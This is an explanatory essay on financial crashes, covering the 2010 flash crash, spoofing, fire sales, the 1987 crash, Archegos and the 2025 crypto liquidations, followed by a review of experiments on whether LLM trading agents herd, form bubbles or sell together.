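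Menkveld and Yueshen's main argument is that once arbitrage between markets stopped working, the seller could reach only the buyers in its own market. Arbitrage normally lets a seller in Chicago reach buyers in New York, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the matching shares. At the widest gap between the two markets, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that prices for the same shares drifted apart across exchanges shortly before the crash, and that the shares whose prices separated first also crashed first.

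They estimate that this cost the seller, the company that supposedly set off the crash, between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the order's value.

The official report describes arbitrageurs carrying the selling into the stock market, which requires that arbitrage worked at least at first. Both accounts can be true if arbitrage worked in the early minutes and then broke down. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and the order of events does not establish the cause, because nervous traders or late data could have driven prices apart and also caused the crash.

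WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* describes a later study by Aldrich and co-authors, which found that published SPY prices became increasingly out of date, starting at about the time the crash began. The delay may have scared traders away, or the surge in trading may have caused the delay.

### Navinder Sarao's deceptive orders

In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with 22 counts including fraud and market manipulation. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Large false offers to sell make it look as if many people want to sell, which can push the price down and let the spoofer profit from the fall. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to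 a year of home detention.

On the day of the crash, Navinder Sarao's orders totaled about $200 million, or roughly 3,600 contracts, and his software replaced or modified them 19,000 times. The CFTC held him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance in the order book. Aldrich and co-authors concluded that the charges were probably overblown.

The $200 million was about 5% of the value of the sell program, and Sarao's orders were designed not to trade. He had been spoofing since 2009 without causing a crash like this one, but Waddell & Reed had also been making large sales for decades without causing one, so his record is weaker evidence in his favour than it seems. The spoofing and the sell program may have mattered only because they coincided in a market already short of buyers.

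Sarao's conduct weakens the claim that everyone acted in good faith. He deliberately distorted the order book, a public signal, so traders who took it at face value were reasoning from false evidence. But spoofing makes money from small price movements, and there is no sign that Sarao wanted prices to collapse across the whole US market. If he didn't, nobody intended the crash, even though his deception may have contributed to it.

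A shared goal would have removed the false orders, but not the sell program or the automatic pauses. How much it would have helped therefore depends on how much the false orders contributed to the crash.

### If everyone had seen the sell program

The seller's secrecy was normal. Kyle and Obizhaeva describe earlier falls in which the public learned about a large seller only afterwards. In January 2008, for example, the French bank Société Générale quietly sold billions of euros of futures that one of its traders had bought without permission, and revealed the sales only after stock markets had plunged worldwide.

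Large sellers hide their plans because other traders could profit from knowing them. If everyone had known at 2:32 that one trader was going to sell 75,000 contracts at any price, some traders would have sold first and bought back later at a lower price. The E-mini would probably have started falling sooner.

But if the plan had been public, potential buyers would also have known that the sale was a hedge and that it would end. Investors with spare cash could have prepared to buy, and share-trading firms would have had less reason to suspect faulty data or unknown news. Publicity would also have drawn attention to the selling rule, which had no price limit, and the company might then have changed it. The fall would most likely have come earlier and been shallower, though this judgement can't be tested.

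Even if every trader had had full information, the price would still have had to fall. The intermediaries would still have been willing to hold only a few thousand contracts, so a lower price would have been needed to persuade others to buy tens of thousands at short notice. The seller could already see the price falling and needed no new information to slow its selling.

Partial information therefore explains the withdrawal of buyers better than it explains the pace of the selling. Trading after the pause supports this. The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than it had sold while prices were falling, and it sold most of them in the next few minutes. That selling kept the E-mini below SPY, but buyers had returned by then, so the market absorbed it while prices rose.

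## Why does selling force more selling?

The company behind the flash crash's sell program could have stopped selling at any time, but investors who have borrowed against their holdings often can't. In what economists call a fire sale, falling prices lead lenders to require these investors to sell, and their selling lowers prices further.

### How a 1% fall can become an 11% fall

Suppose a fund buys shares worth 100 with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own, which is its equity. Its lenders require equity of at least a tenth of the shares' value. If the share price falls by 1%, the shares are worth 99 and the fund still owes 90, so its equity is 9. With that equity it can hold only 90 of shares, so it has to sell 9 and use the money to repay debt.

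How bad this gets depends on how far the sale moves the price. The table compares a liquid market, where selling 9 lowers the price by 0.5%, with an illiquid one, where the same sale lowers it by 1.5%. In both markets, the price drop is proportional to the amount sold.

| Round | Liquid: fund sells | Liquid: price then falls | Illiquid: fund sells | Illiquid: price then falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
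| 1 | 9.0 | 0.50% | 9.0 | 1.50% |
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.23% | 12.2 | 2.03% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.10% | 13.9 | 2.32% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.04% | 12.8 | 2.13% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.02% | 9.0 | 1.49% |
| All rounds, including the first 1% fall | 16 | 1.9% | 66 | 11.4% |

In the illiquid market, the sales grow for three rounds, then shrink only because the fund is running out of shares. By the end, the fund has lost almost three-quarters of its equity. The sales start to grow if selling 9 lowers the price by more than about 1.1%.

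Nothing in this example is hidden from the fund, which could work out the whole table in advance and would still have to sell. If ten funds, each a tenth of the size, took its place, each would sell 0.9 in the first round. That sale alone would lower the price by only 0.15% in the illiquid market, so each fund can reasonably ignore its own effect, but together they cause the same 11% fall. A fund that borrows more makes the fall worse for the other nine, and because of this externality, funds borrow too much even if they understand the danger. By the two tests for sorting failures, full information would not end the problem, but a shared goal would, because the funds would then borrow less from the start.

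### When lenders raise their requirements

Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this loop a loss spiral in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*. They also describe a margin spiral, in which lenders respond to falling prices by raising the margin, the equity they require. If the lenders in the example raise it from 10% to 15% after the first 1% fall, the fund's equity of 9 supports only 60 of shares, so the fund has to sell 39 instead of 9.

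Hidden information matters more here because a lender may not know why a price fell. If the cause was bad news, the lender has good reason to ask for a larger margin as protection, since in the model large news makes further large moves more likely. But if somebody was simply in a hurry to sell, the price will probably recover, and a lender who knows this could safely ask for a smaller margin. A lender who can't tell the two cases apart may raise margins just when traders are short of money.

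Margins on S&P 500 futures rose in the crises of 1987, 1990, 1998 and 2007. In October 1987 they went from $5,000 to $15,000 a contract. That increase came over the few days after the crash, so the margin spiral probably explains little of the fall on the day itself.

The model also predicts that losses will spread between unrelated assets if the same traders hold them. In November 2026, gold fell by about 9% in a week when US technology shares slumped. NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Crashed, So Why Did Gold Fall 9%?* (2026) attributes this to investors selling gold to meet margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more collateral. Gold fell that Friday even though bond yields and the dollar also fell, which normally supports its price. This fits the model, but analysts inferred the forced sales from prices, and expectations of higher interest rates were already pushing gold down.

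### Risk that comes from measuring risk

A fund or lender that uses recent price swings to decide how much risk to take helps cause the next swings. The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call the result endogenous risk, risk that the financial system itself generates or amplifies. Danielsson (2024), in *Endogenous Risk*, compares it to poker, where a player's actions affect the outcome, unlike in roulette.

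Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, define the level of risk as a fixed point, where the risk people act on equals the risk their actions produce. For example, suppose news alone would move prices by 1% a day, and each percentage point of movement traders expect makes them trade in ways that add half a point. If they expect 1%, prices move 1.5%. If they then expect 1.5%, prices move 1.75%, and the process eventually settles at 2%. If each expected point adds 0.8 points instead, the same news leads to daily moves of 5%.

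The Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics illustrates the idea with London's Millennium Bridge, which closed two days after it opened in 2000. Engineers had tested the bridge. But when it swayed slightly, each walker sensibly adjusted their step, and because everyone did so at the same time, the bridge swayed more.

### Sales that nobody else knows about

In the 1980s, many pension funds bought a service called portfolio insurance. The provider followed a rule of selling index futures as prices fell and buying them back as prices rose. This was meant to limit the fund's losses, but the provider did not promise to cover them. The rule imitates a put option, the right to sell at a set price.

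Grossman (1987), in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, published two months before the crash of October 1987, argued that imitating put options with a selling rule hides information that real options would reveal. If people buy real put options, the options' price rises, and everyone can see that many investors want protection. A selling rule has no public price, so nobody can tell how many others plan to sell in the same circumstances.

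His model has three dates:

1. Some fraction of investors adopt the selling rule, and nobody else knows how many. Meanwhile, potential buyers decide how much money to keep ready for bargains and commit the rest elsewhere.
2. News arrives and the rule produces its trades. The price depends on the news, on the number of investors using the rule, and on the money that buyers kept ready.
3. The price returns to the level that the news justifies.

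If programmed sales will be either 10 or 50, with equal odds, buyers might prepare for the average and keep enough money ready to buy 30. When sales turn out to be 50, the last 20 have no prepared buyer, and the price must fall further to attract one. Buyers in this model know the shares are cheap, but their money is tied up in something like mortgages, which they can't sell quickly.

Gennotte and Leland's *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990) adds a reason why buyers with money might also stay away. In its model, investors use prices to work out what others know, so a price drop caused by mechanical sales can look like bad news. Suppose an investor believes that bad news arrives on 10% of days and always causes heavy selling, which occurs on only 5% of other days. When she sees heavy selling, she should put the chance of bad news at 69%. If she knew that the sales came from a hedging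 rule and would have happened anyway, she would leave it at 10%.

Gennotte and Leland show that this misreading can make markets far less liquid than older models implied, so even a small amount of hedging can cause a sudden crash.

### The crash of October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%, with no news on a similar scale. Portfolio insurance had grown quickly before the crash. In September 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *New 'Program' Trading Alters Face of Market* reported that it covered pension funds with $30 billion in assets. The Brady Commission, the presidential task force that investigated the crash, estimated that a year later it covered $60 billion to $90 billion in assets.

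Prices had already dropped in the week before the crash. According to the commission, the insurers' rules called for at least $12 billion of sales by that Friday, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. More than $8 billion of selling was therefore overdue before Monday's news. Some traders guessed this and sold first. Their partial knowledge of the insurers' plans may have made the fall worse, since it encouraged early selling but was too limited to attract buyers.

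The economist Merton Miller, quoted in *Crash showed danger of 'insured' assets* (1997), thought there was "some justification" for the belief that the insurers' sales overwhelmed market makers in New York and Chicago. Hidden information may not have been necessary, though. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva compare five crashes, including this one, with large orders that institutions execute routinely. After adjusting for how quickly business normally moves in each market, they find that the sales in the crashes, which had looked small, were big enough to explain the falls.

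If they are right, we don't need a special theory of confusion to explain the 1987 crash. Information may still have mattered, though. Buyers usually can't see the reasons behind routine orders either, so some of the ordinary effect of an order on the price may come from buyers' fear that the seller knows something they don't.

Two other facts count against an explanation based on portfolio insurance alone. Share prices fell sharply in many countries where hardly anyone used it. And the Dow took more than a year to regain its level of the Friday before the crash, whereas in Grossman's model the damage from programmed sales is temporary. Investors had probably also changed their minds about what shares were worth. Hayne Leland, who co-wrote the 1990 paper, was a founder of the firm that invented portfolio insurance.

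### The quantitative funds in August 2007

The losses of August 2007 are a clearer case because the wider stock market played little part in them. In the week of 6 August, hedge funds that choose shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses. One Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30% of its value in a week.

Many of these funds were market-neutral. They bought shares that their models favoured and bet against shares that their models disliked, so a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out. This does not protect a fund when another fund closes the same bets. Suppose a fund with equity of 25 owns shares worth 100 and has borrowed and sold other shares worth 100. A larger fund with the same positions closes them quickly, which pushes the first group down by 2% and the second up by 2%. The smaller fund loses 4, or 16% of its equity, even though the market average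 may not have moved. It may then have to close some of its own positions, which causes losses for other funds that hold them.

In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggested that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, possibly because of a margin call on unrelated investments. They proposed that the resulting losses forced similar funds to cut their own positions, which caused further losses on 9 August. The funds' strategies rebounded strongly the next day.

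The rebound is the best evidence for this explanation, because prices would probably not have reversed so soon if bad news had caused the losses. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares the returns from 3 to 14 August with the path that a model of forced selling predicts.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions, so they tested the idea by simulating a simple trading strategy on past prices and seeing when it would have lost money. In a longer study, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to date the first wave of selling to 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and a larger one to the morning and early afternoon of 6 August. They also found that some market makers withdrew from 8 August. This evidence supports their hypothesis, but it doesn't identify the first seller or prove why it sold.

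Borrowing is the main alternative explanation, or perhaps part of the same one. As more money went into these strategies, their returns fell, and funds borrowed more to keep their profits up. LeCompte, summarizing the 2007 paper *No Fire Exit at the Overcrowded Hedge Fund Party?*, writes that the borrowing they needed had increased 4.5 times by 2007. He puts the August losses at 11 to 12 standard deviations, which would essentially never happen under a normal distribution. The likely mistake was estimating risk from a period when similar funds weren't all trying to get out at once.

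If the funds had been able to see one another's positions in July, it probably would have helped, since a fund that knew how many others held the same shares might have borrowed less. By 6 August it could have made things worse, because every fund would have known that the others might soon have to sell and would have wanted to sell first.

### Archegos and its banks

Archegos was a New York firm that managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune. It borrowed money from several banks to make huge bets on shares, as Paul, Weiss' *Credit Suisse Publishes Independent Review of Archegos Losses* explains. When the shares fell, it could not meet its margin calls and defaulted on 25 March 2021. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) puts that bank's loss at about $5.5 billion.

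Archegos made most of its bets through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client whatever a share earns. The banks usually bought the shares themselves as a hedge, so Archegos did not appear in public filings as an owner. Each bank knew what it had financed, but not how many of the same shares the other banks held for Archegos. Archegos also misled the banks, and a jury convicted its founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud in 2024.

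A constructed example shows why the total matters. Six banks have each financed $10 billion of the same shares and hold $1.5 billion of the client's money as protection. Selling $10 billion of the shares takes 6 percentage points off their starting price. A bank that thinks it would be selling alone expects to get 3% less than the starting price on average, so it needs only $0.3 billion of protection and feels very safe. In fact all six have to sell:

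| Order of selling | Average discount | Bank's loss after using its protection |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 0 |
| Second | 9% | 0 |
| Third | 15% | 0 |
| Fourth | 21% | $0.6 billion |
| Fifth | 27% | $1.2 billion |
| Sixth | 33% | $1.8 billion |

If the banks had known the client's total positions when they made the loans, they would have asked for more protection. Once the client defaults, though, knowing the total only gives each bank a reason to sell quickly. The real banks finally learned the total on the evening of 25 March, when Archegos told them that it had about $120 billion of positions and $9 billion to $10 billion of equity left. It asked them to hold off while it sold gradually, but they didn't agree to wait. The missing information therefore helps explain how the position got so large, but the banks raced to sell because their interests conflicted, even though they knew its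 size by then.

Even the first half of that explanation fits Credit Suisse poorly. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*, the investigation found that the bank's systems had detected the risks and that staff "systematically ignored" them. Days before the default, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos. None of the other Wall Street banks could see the whole position either, yet they lost much less, so something else must explain the difference.

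Credit Suisse's Archegos loss was partly a failure to pass information on inside the bank. Hetzner (2021) recounts in *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss* that senior managers did not know how much the bank had at stake until Archegos collapsed. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster* adds that the business had two heads, each of whom thought the other was running it. But the bank had also knowingly accepted less margin to keep a client happy, and nobody needed more information to see that this was risky.

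### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges carry out forced sales automatically, which makes the loop much faster. Traders there use perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that someone who puts up $1,000 to bet that $10,000 of bitcoin will rise has nothing left after a fall of about 10%. To avoid further losses itself, the exchange closes the position at or before that point by selling the contracts.

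On 10 October 2025, US President Donald Trump threatened China with new tariffs. Bitcoin fell from $122,000 to about $105,000, and lower on some exchanges. Within 24 hours, exchanges had closed $19.3 billion of positions belonging to more than 1.6 million traders, according to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin’s $55K Crash Was Historic* (2026). Almost $17 billion of the closed positions were bets on rising prices.

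Some traders who had bet correctly lost their positions too. If an exchange can't close losing positions at prices that cover what their owners owe, it may instead close winning positions on the other side, which is called auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about $2.05 billion of such closures that day on one exchange, Hyperliquid, many of them within five minutes. A trader who owned coins and had bet on a fall only as a hedge could suddenly lose the hedge and have good reason to sell the coins as well.

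Public news clearly started this fall, unlike the one in August 2007, but it is harder to establish how much forced selling then added. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven such episodes and describes the process as "subcritical branching", which means that each forced sale sets off less than one more on average. The loop would then die out without new shocks, like the liquid market in the first table, but it could still do a lot of damage. If each sale leads to 0.8 more on average, every initial sale becomes five in total. The study's detailed trading records begin in May 2025, so it could measure the process directly in only one of the seven episodes.

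Researchers also struggle to observe the forced sales. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that Binance, the largest crypto exchange, no longer provides its public record of individual liquidations. Without a commercial source, researchers have to infer each day's forced sales as they unfolded from the number of open contracts and whether buyers or sellers were in more of a hurry. That makes it hard to test whether other traders mistook forced sales for informed ones. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's commentary, lists a deliberate attack, excessive borrowing and poorly regulated market makers among the causes that people still dispute.

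Large totals of forced sales can also mislead, because falling prices cause forced sales whether or not those sales then lower prices much. In October 2026, South Korea's main share index fell by more than 5% on a Tuesday and more than 7% two days later. The Korea Times' *KOSPI rout deepens retail losses, fuels forced selling fears* (2026) reports that brokers' forced sales rose from about 6.4 billion won a day the week before to 59.35 billion won on the Tuesday. That was a ninefold increase, but it was still less than 0.2% of the 34.25 trillion won that investors owed their brokers.

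## Do AI trading agents make markets more fragile?

LLM agents are starting to make some trading decisions. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve working paper, sets out two opposing predictions about their effect. LLM agents might apply the same logic every day and panic less than people, which would dampen bubbles and crashes. Or they might have picked up human biases from their training data, which includes a lot of social media. Other economists add that if many firms use the same few models, their agents may all trade the same way at once.

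Both sides could be partly right, because agents can make correlated choices without copying one another.

### A herding experiment, repeated with LLM agents

Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran the original experiment in London with 32 finance professionals and published it in 2009. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. Traders see all earlier trades and have a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They state what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one, and a computerised dealer adjusts the price after each trade.

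The experiment had two versions, which match the cases Avery and Zemsky analysed. In one, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so a trader should always follow her own signal. In the other, the dealer thinks there is only a 15% chance that anything has changed the asset's value, so the price moves too slowly and copying the majority can be profitable.

For the revised paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) ran both versions on four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro) and averaged the results:

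| Decision | Professionals, price adjusts fully | LLM agents, price adjusts fully | Professionals, price adjusts slowly | LLM agents, price adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Don't trade whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
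| Trade against either signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The LLM agents never herded, even though copying the majority would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of their decisions with the slow price. When they ignored their signals, they always traded against the majority. Copying would have been profitable in about 40% of the professionals' decisions, but they did it in only about 4%, by Hansen and Lee's estimate.

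### Agents that ignored one another

The agents' explanations suggest that they avoided herding by ignoring the other traders. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. A Claude 3.7 agent calculated that the asset would be worth 30 after a bad signal, so it should sell. That is correct for a trader who has seen no trades. But given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 even after a bad signal, so the agent should have bought.

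The same mistake explains the trades against the majority. An agent that looks only at its signal never values the asset above 70, so once the price passes 70, it sells regardless of which signal it received.

This is localised reasoning, and it cost the agents money. With the slow price, their expected earnings averaged 3.8 units, compared with 15 for agents that Hansen and Lee told when copying would be profitable. But the mistake helped the market, because traders who stick to their own signals keep adding new information to the price. In simulations of 100 trading periods, the ordinary agents brought the price close to the asset's true value.

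The agents that knew when to copy did so in 47% of their decisions. In three-quarters of their simulated markets, the final price was within 0.13 of the true value. In the worst one, it was off by 99.99, almost the largest error possible. Hansen and Lee attribute such cases to cascades that began with a wrong signal. A bank that tunes its trading agents for profit, as most presumably would, could therefore remove a mistake that had been keeping prices stable. The simulations assume that agents make each type of decision at a fixed rate whatever the market does, which is doubtful in a crash.

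### When the private signals aren't private

Haoyang Liu, in a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, points out that almost all the information available to AI is public. The paper's experiment gave each agent an independent signal, so Liu's point may be the most important objection to finding the results reassuring.

Suppose eight traders each follow a signal that is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, more than half the traders trade in the wrong direction about 6% of the time. If all eight signals come from one public report that they all interpret the same way, all eight trade in the wrong direction 30% of the time. No trader copies another in either case, so the experiment would class them all as rational.

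Agents that share a model can also all misread information in the same way. Hansen and Lee tried a version in which green meant good news and red meant bad, and the agents followed their signals 98.5% of the time. When they swapped the colours and explained the swap in the instructions, the figure fell to 50.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 was hardly affected. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026) reports a similar problem in investment advice, where irrelevant cues changed models' recommendations even though their probability estimates stayed close to correct.

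Liu also notes that the human results date from before 2009 and suggests a simpler explanation for the lack of herding. Finance professionals help produce training data for these models and may have taught them not to herd.

### Bubbles among agents that forecast prices

Early experiments with whole markets also suggested that LLM agents would trade calmly. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a classic design in which human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes, even though they know what the asset is worth. LLM agents mostly priced it near that value. Another version of the paper, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), reports that this difference from human traders persisted after dividend shocks and when the agents had experience of the market.

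Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found much more variety in a different task. Six agents advise pension funds by forecasting the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset pays a dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3/0.05 = 60. Higher forecasts raise demand, and the price in each period is

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

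The price is 60 if every agent forecasts 60 and about 193 if every agent forecasts 200, so a mistaken forecast turns out to be nearly right when all the agents share it. Agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price, and nothing if they miss by more than 7.

The researchers ran markets in which all six agents used the same model, for 15 models, and compared them with earlier human results. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. These are some of the results, with peak prices worked out from the reported overpricing:

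| Forecasters | Markets | Share with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 0% | 95 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 |

Five of the 15 models produced bubbles. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the weakest models can't extrapolate a trend well enough to start a bubble, and that the strongest calculate that the asset is worth 60. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers turned its reasoning off.

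The strongest models were less stable when they traded alongside different models. Six different models traded in one market, although only two of them produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs, and in six runs the trouble came after a calm first half. A regulator who had tested each model separately would have had little idea what to expect in these markets.

A trading agent that is better at its job can make the market less stable. Even if it knows the right price, it has a good reason to forecast a different one when the other agents do. Suppose the right price is 60, but five of six agents forecast 300. The market price is then about 250, so an agent that forecasts 60 misses by 190 and earns nothing. When researchers put one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it began at 60, then predicted the others' forecasts and joined the trend. It earned 536 per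 period, and the average bubble lost half its peak value in 5.9 periods, compared with 8.6 in a market of six Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously in the same position, earning 320 per period and slowing the swings.

Gemini drew on more than its instructions, since it sometimes referred to the price formula, which they did not include. It and several other advanced models also recognised the original experiment, published in 2008. Saxena and colleagues argue that this didn't drive their main results, because no model reproduced the human results exactly. But this familiarity with the experiment still makes the strongest models' calm trading harder to interpret.

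*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also found human-like habits in fourteen frontier models trading in a simulated auction. The models extrapolated from past prices and showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell winning investments too soon and keep losing ones too long. They also acted on their expectations more consistently than people do, so a biased forecast would affect their trades more directly.

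### Two hundred agents and live prices

In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 LLM agents $100,000 each in imaginary money to trade real shares, rather than artificial assets, over seven US trading days in October 2026. Each of four models was used for five groups of ten agents. One group per model was isolated, while agents in the other four could read one another's posts or notes, and no agents were asked to agree.

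Agents running on the same model made similar trades even without contact. All 50 agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten isolated ones. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second.

Communication increased this overlap for some models. Pairs of isolated DeepSeek agents had on average 14% of their money in the same investments, excluding an index fund that every agent could use as a neutral holding. In the DeepSeek groups that communicated, the figure was 30% to 40%. But agents in Claude's two collaborative groups overlapped slightly less than those in its isolated group.

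The clearest difference was in selling. The table gives the share of sales that came within 30 minutes of a groupmate's sale of the same stock:

| Model | Isolated group | Four communicating groups |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 53% to 91% |
| Grok 4.6 | 31% | 40% to 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34% | 60% to 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53% | 62% to 71% |

Part of the increase may come from the extra overlap in the agents' holdings, since two agents can only sell the same stock together if both own it. Only 37 of the 314 matching sales in the communicating groups came from automatic stop orders, so the agents chose to make most of these sales.

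The agents seem to have influenced each other's trading over days rather than minutes. Seeing a groupmate's new post made an agent more likely to reuse its wording that morning, but had no detectable effect on that morning's trades. Selling rules spread more slowly. In one Claude group, all ten agents eventually set their TSMC stop orders between $438 and $442, eight of them at exactly $440. If enough real money were traded this way, a small fall in price could set off a wave of sales. Members of that group also staggered some of their selling prices to avoid all selling at once.

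Shared notes also spread stale information. One DeepSeek agent mistook a report about a March attack for news of a new one and used it to justify holding energy shares. A second agent repeated the claim within minutes. A third checked the story and published a correction. The correction reached the first agent the next day, but that agent's notes still described a new attack three days later.

The researchers ran only one group for each combination of model and communication type, and they chose their analysis methods after seeing interim results. The consistent pattern in sales is therefore more persuasive than any single group's figures.

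### Why the tasks give different answers

LLM agents herded strongly on visible counts in the song markets but ignored earlier trades in the Federal Reserve experiment. The moving price can't fully explain the difference, because when Hansen and Lee fixed the price, the agents still followed their own signals over 99% of the time, although copying would have paid in about a third of decisions. A more likely reason is the kind of private information the agents had. An agent with a signal that is right 70% of the time can calculate a value without looking at anyone else, but it can't calculate one from a song title, so it has more reason to use the counts in the song markets.

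Agents' behavior also depends on what they are rewarded for. Trading an asset for its final value rewards an agent for estimating that value correctly, while the forecasting task rewards it for predicting what the other forecasters will say. Real investors care about both, and those who expect to sell soon care more about what others will pay.

The effect of algorithmic monoculture, where all trading agents use the same model, depends on how that model behaves. A market of six Gemini 3 Flash agents was stable, and mixing in other models made it unpredictable. But if the shared model is wrong, no agent with a different model is there to correct the price.

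Instructions can also change the result, but not reliably. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of trading by 32 agents. Every ten days, each agent chose between following price trends and studying company accounts. Half of the agents had a personality prompt that favoured herding. The prompt made agents significantly more likely to join the majority style in only one of four models, and with 16 comparisons, one such result could easily be chance. Many other simulations fix each agent's style at the start, so their agents can't abandon a sensible strategy as Gemini did.

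### What official bodies warn about

Official concern is mostly about shared models and suppliers. Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 warning about market concentration from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. They also cite a 2024 report on the risk that firms adopt similar models, published by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, and the International Monetary Fund's 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, which lists herding among the most cited risks of generative AI in capital markets. The review *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) finds similar concerns about outside suppliers and correlated behaviour in reports from the Bank for International Settlements and the OECD.

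As in the El Farol bar problem, even a weak correlation between agents' choices can cause large imbalances between buying and selling. If 1,000 agents each buy or sell one share, a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' choices makes the typical imbalance about ten times as large as it would be if they chose independently.

Dependence on a few suppliers is a separate risk, because an outage could stop many firms' agents at once even if they trade differently. Speed is another risk. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in 2024 that AI will probably make future crises more intense because it reacts to shocks so quickly.

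The herding experiment doesn't rule out these risks, and Hansen and Lee say they did not examine shared models. But the warnings are mainly arguments about what could happen, and don't show that LLM agents have already destabilised a market.

### How much LLMs trade today

Many people use LLMs for financial advice. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group survey that found 56% of UK adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year. Of the AI users, 37% had used it for investment research and recommendations. Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 study by Cheng and co-authors that used ChatGPT outages to show that investors rely on ChatGPT enough for it to affect their trading and market outcomes.

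Autonomous trading with real money is harder to measure. In a 2025 contest called Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six LLMs $10,000 each to trade on their own in real markets. The contest showed that LLMs can trade autonomously, but $60,000 is too little to reveal much about their effect on market stability. None of these figures measures the share of trades that LLM agents make without a person's approval, so claims that they already make markets more fragile are conjecture.

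### What simulated markets leave out

A crash like those of 1987 or 2010 needs traders to sell together and their sales to move the price. Forced selling can then make the crash worse. No experiment here combines all three. Fayaz and colleagues observed agents selling together, but the orders were imaginary and couldn't affect market prices. Even with real money, the agents' 200 accounts would have held $20 million, about half a percent of the sell program of May 2010. In *Machine Spirits*, forecasts move the price, but nobody has to borrow, meet a margin call or find a buyer.

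The evidence therefore shows that LLM agents can make correlated choices and that testing them one at a time can miss this, but it isn't enough to tell whether real markets would crash more often, let alone how much more often.

Real markets also have safeguards that the experiments lack, which could make them either more or less stable. Limits on capital stop an agent from pushing up a price indefinitely, but they can also force it to sell when the price falls. Human supervisors might catch a strange order, such as one based on an outdated report, but they might also all switch their agents off at once, as automated firms did in 2010, and leave nobody to buy.

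Whether a trading halt stops a crash depends on who is waiting to buy. During the 2010 flash crash, a five-second halt was enough for buyers to return to the E-mini market. If most potential buyers used the same model as the sellers, they might interpret the news the same way and still not buy after a halt.

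## How can an investigator tell a failure of the whole from one agent's mistake?

In the forecasting markets, a Gemini 3 Flash agent traded calmly among copies of itself but joined a bubble among Qwen agents. A test of a single agent has to hold the rest of the system fixed, so it can't reveal a failure that depends on how the others respond. Testing every possible team soon becomes impractical, since ten models can fill three roles in 1,000 ways. Reid and colleagues recommend testing groups in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to real harm.

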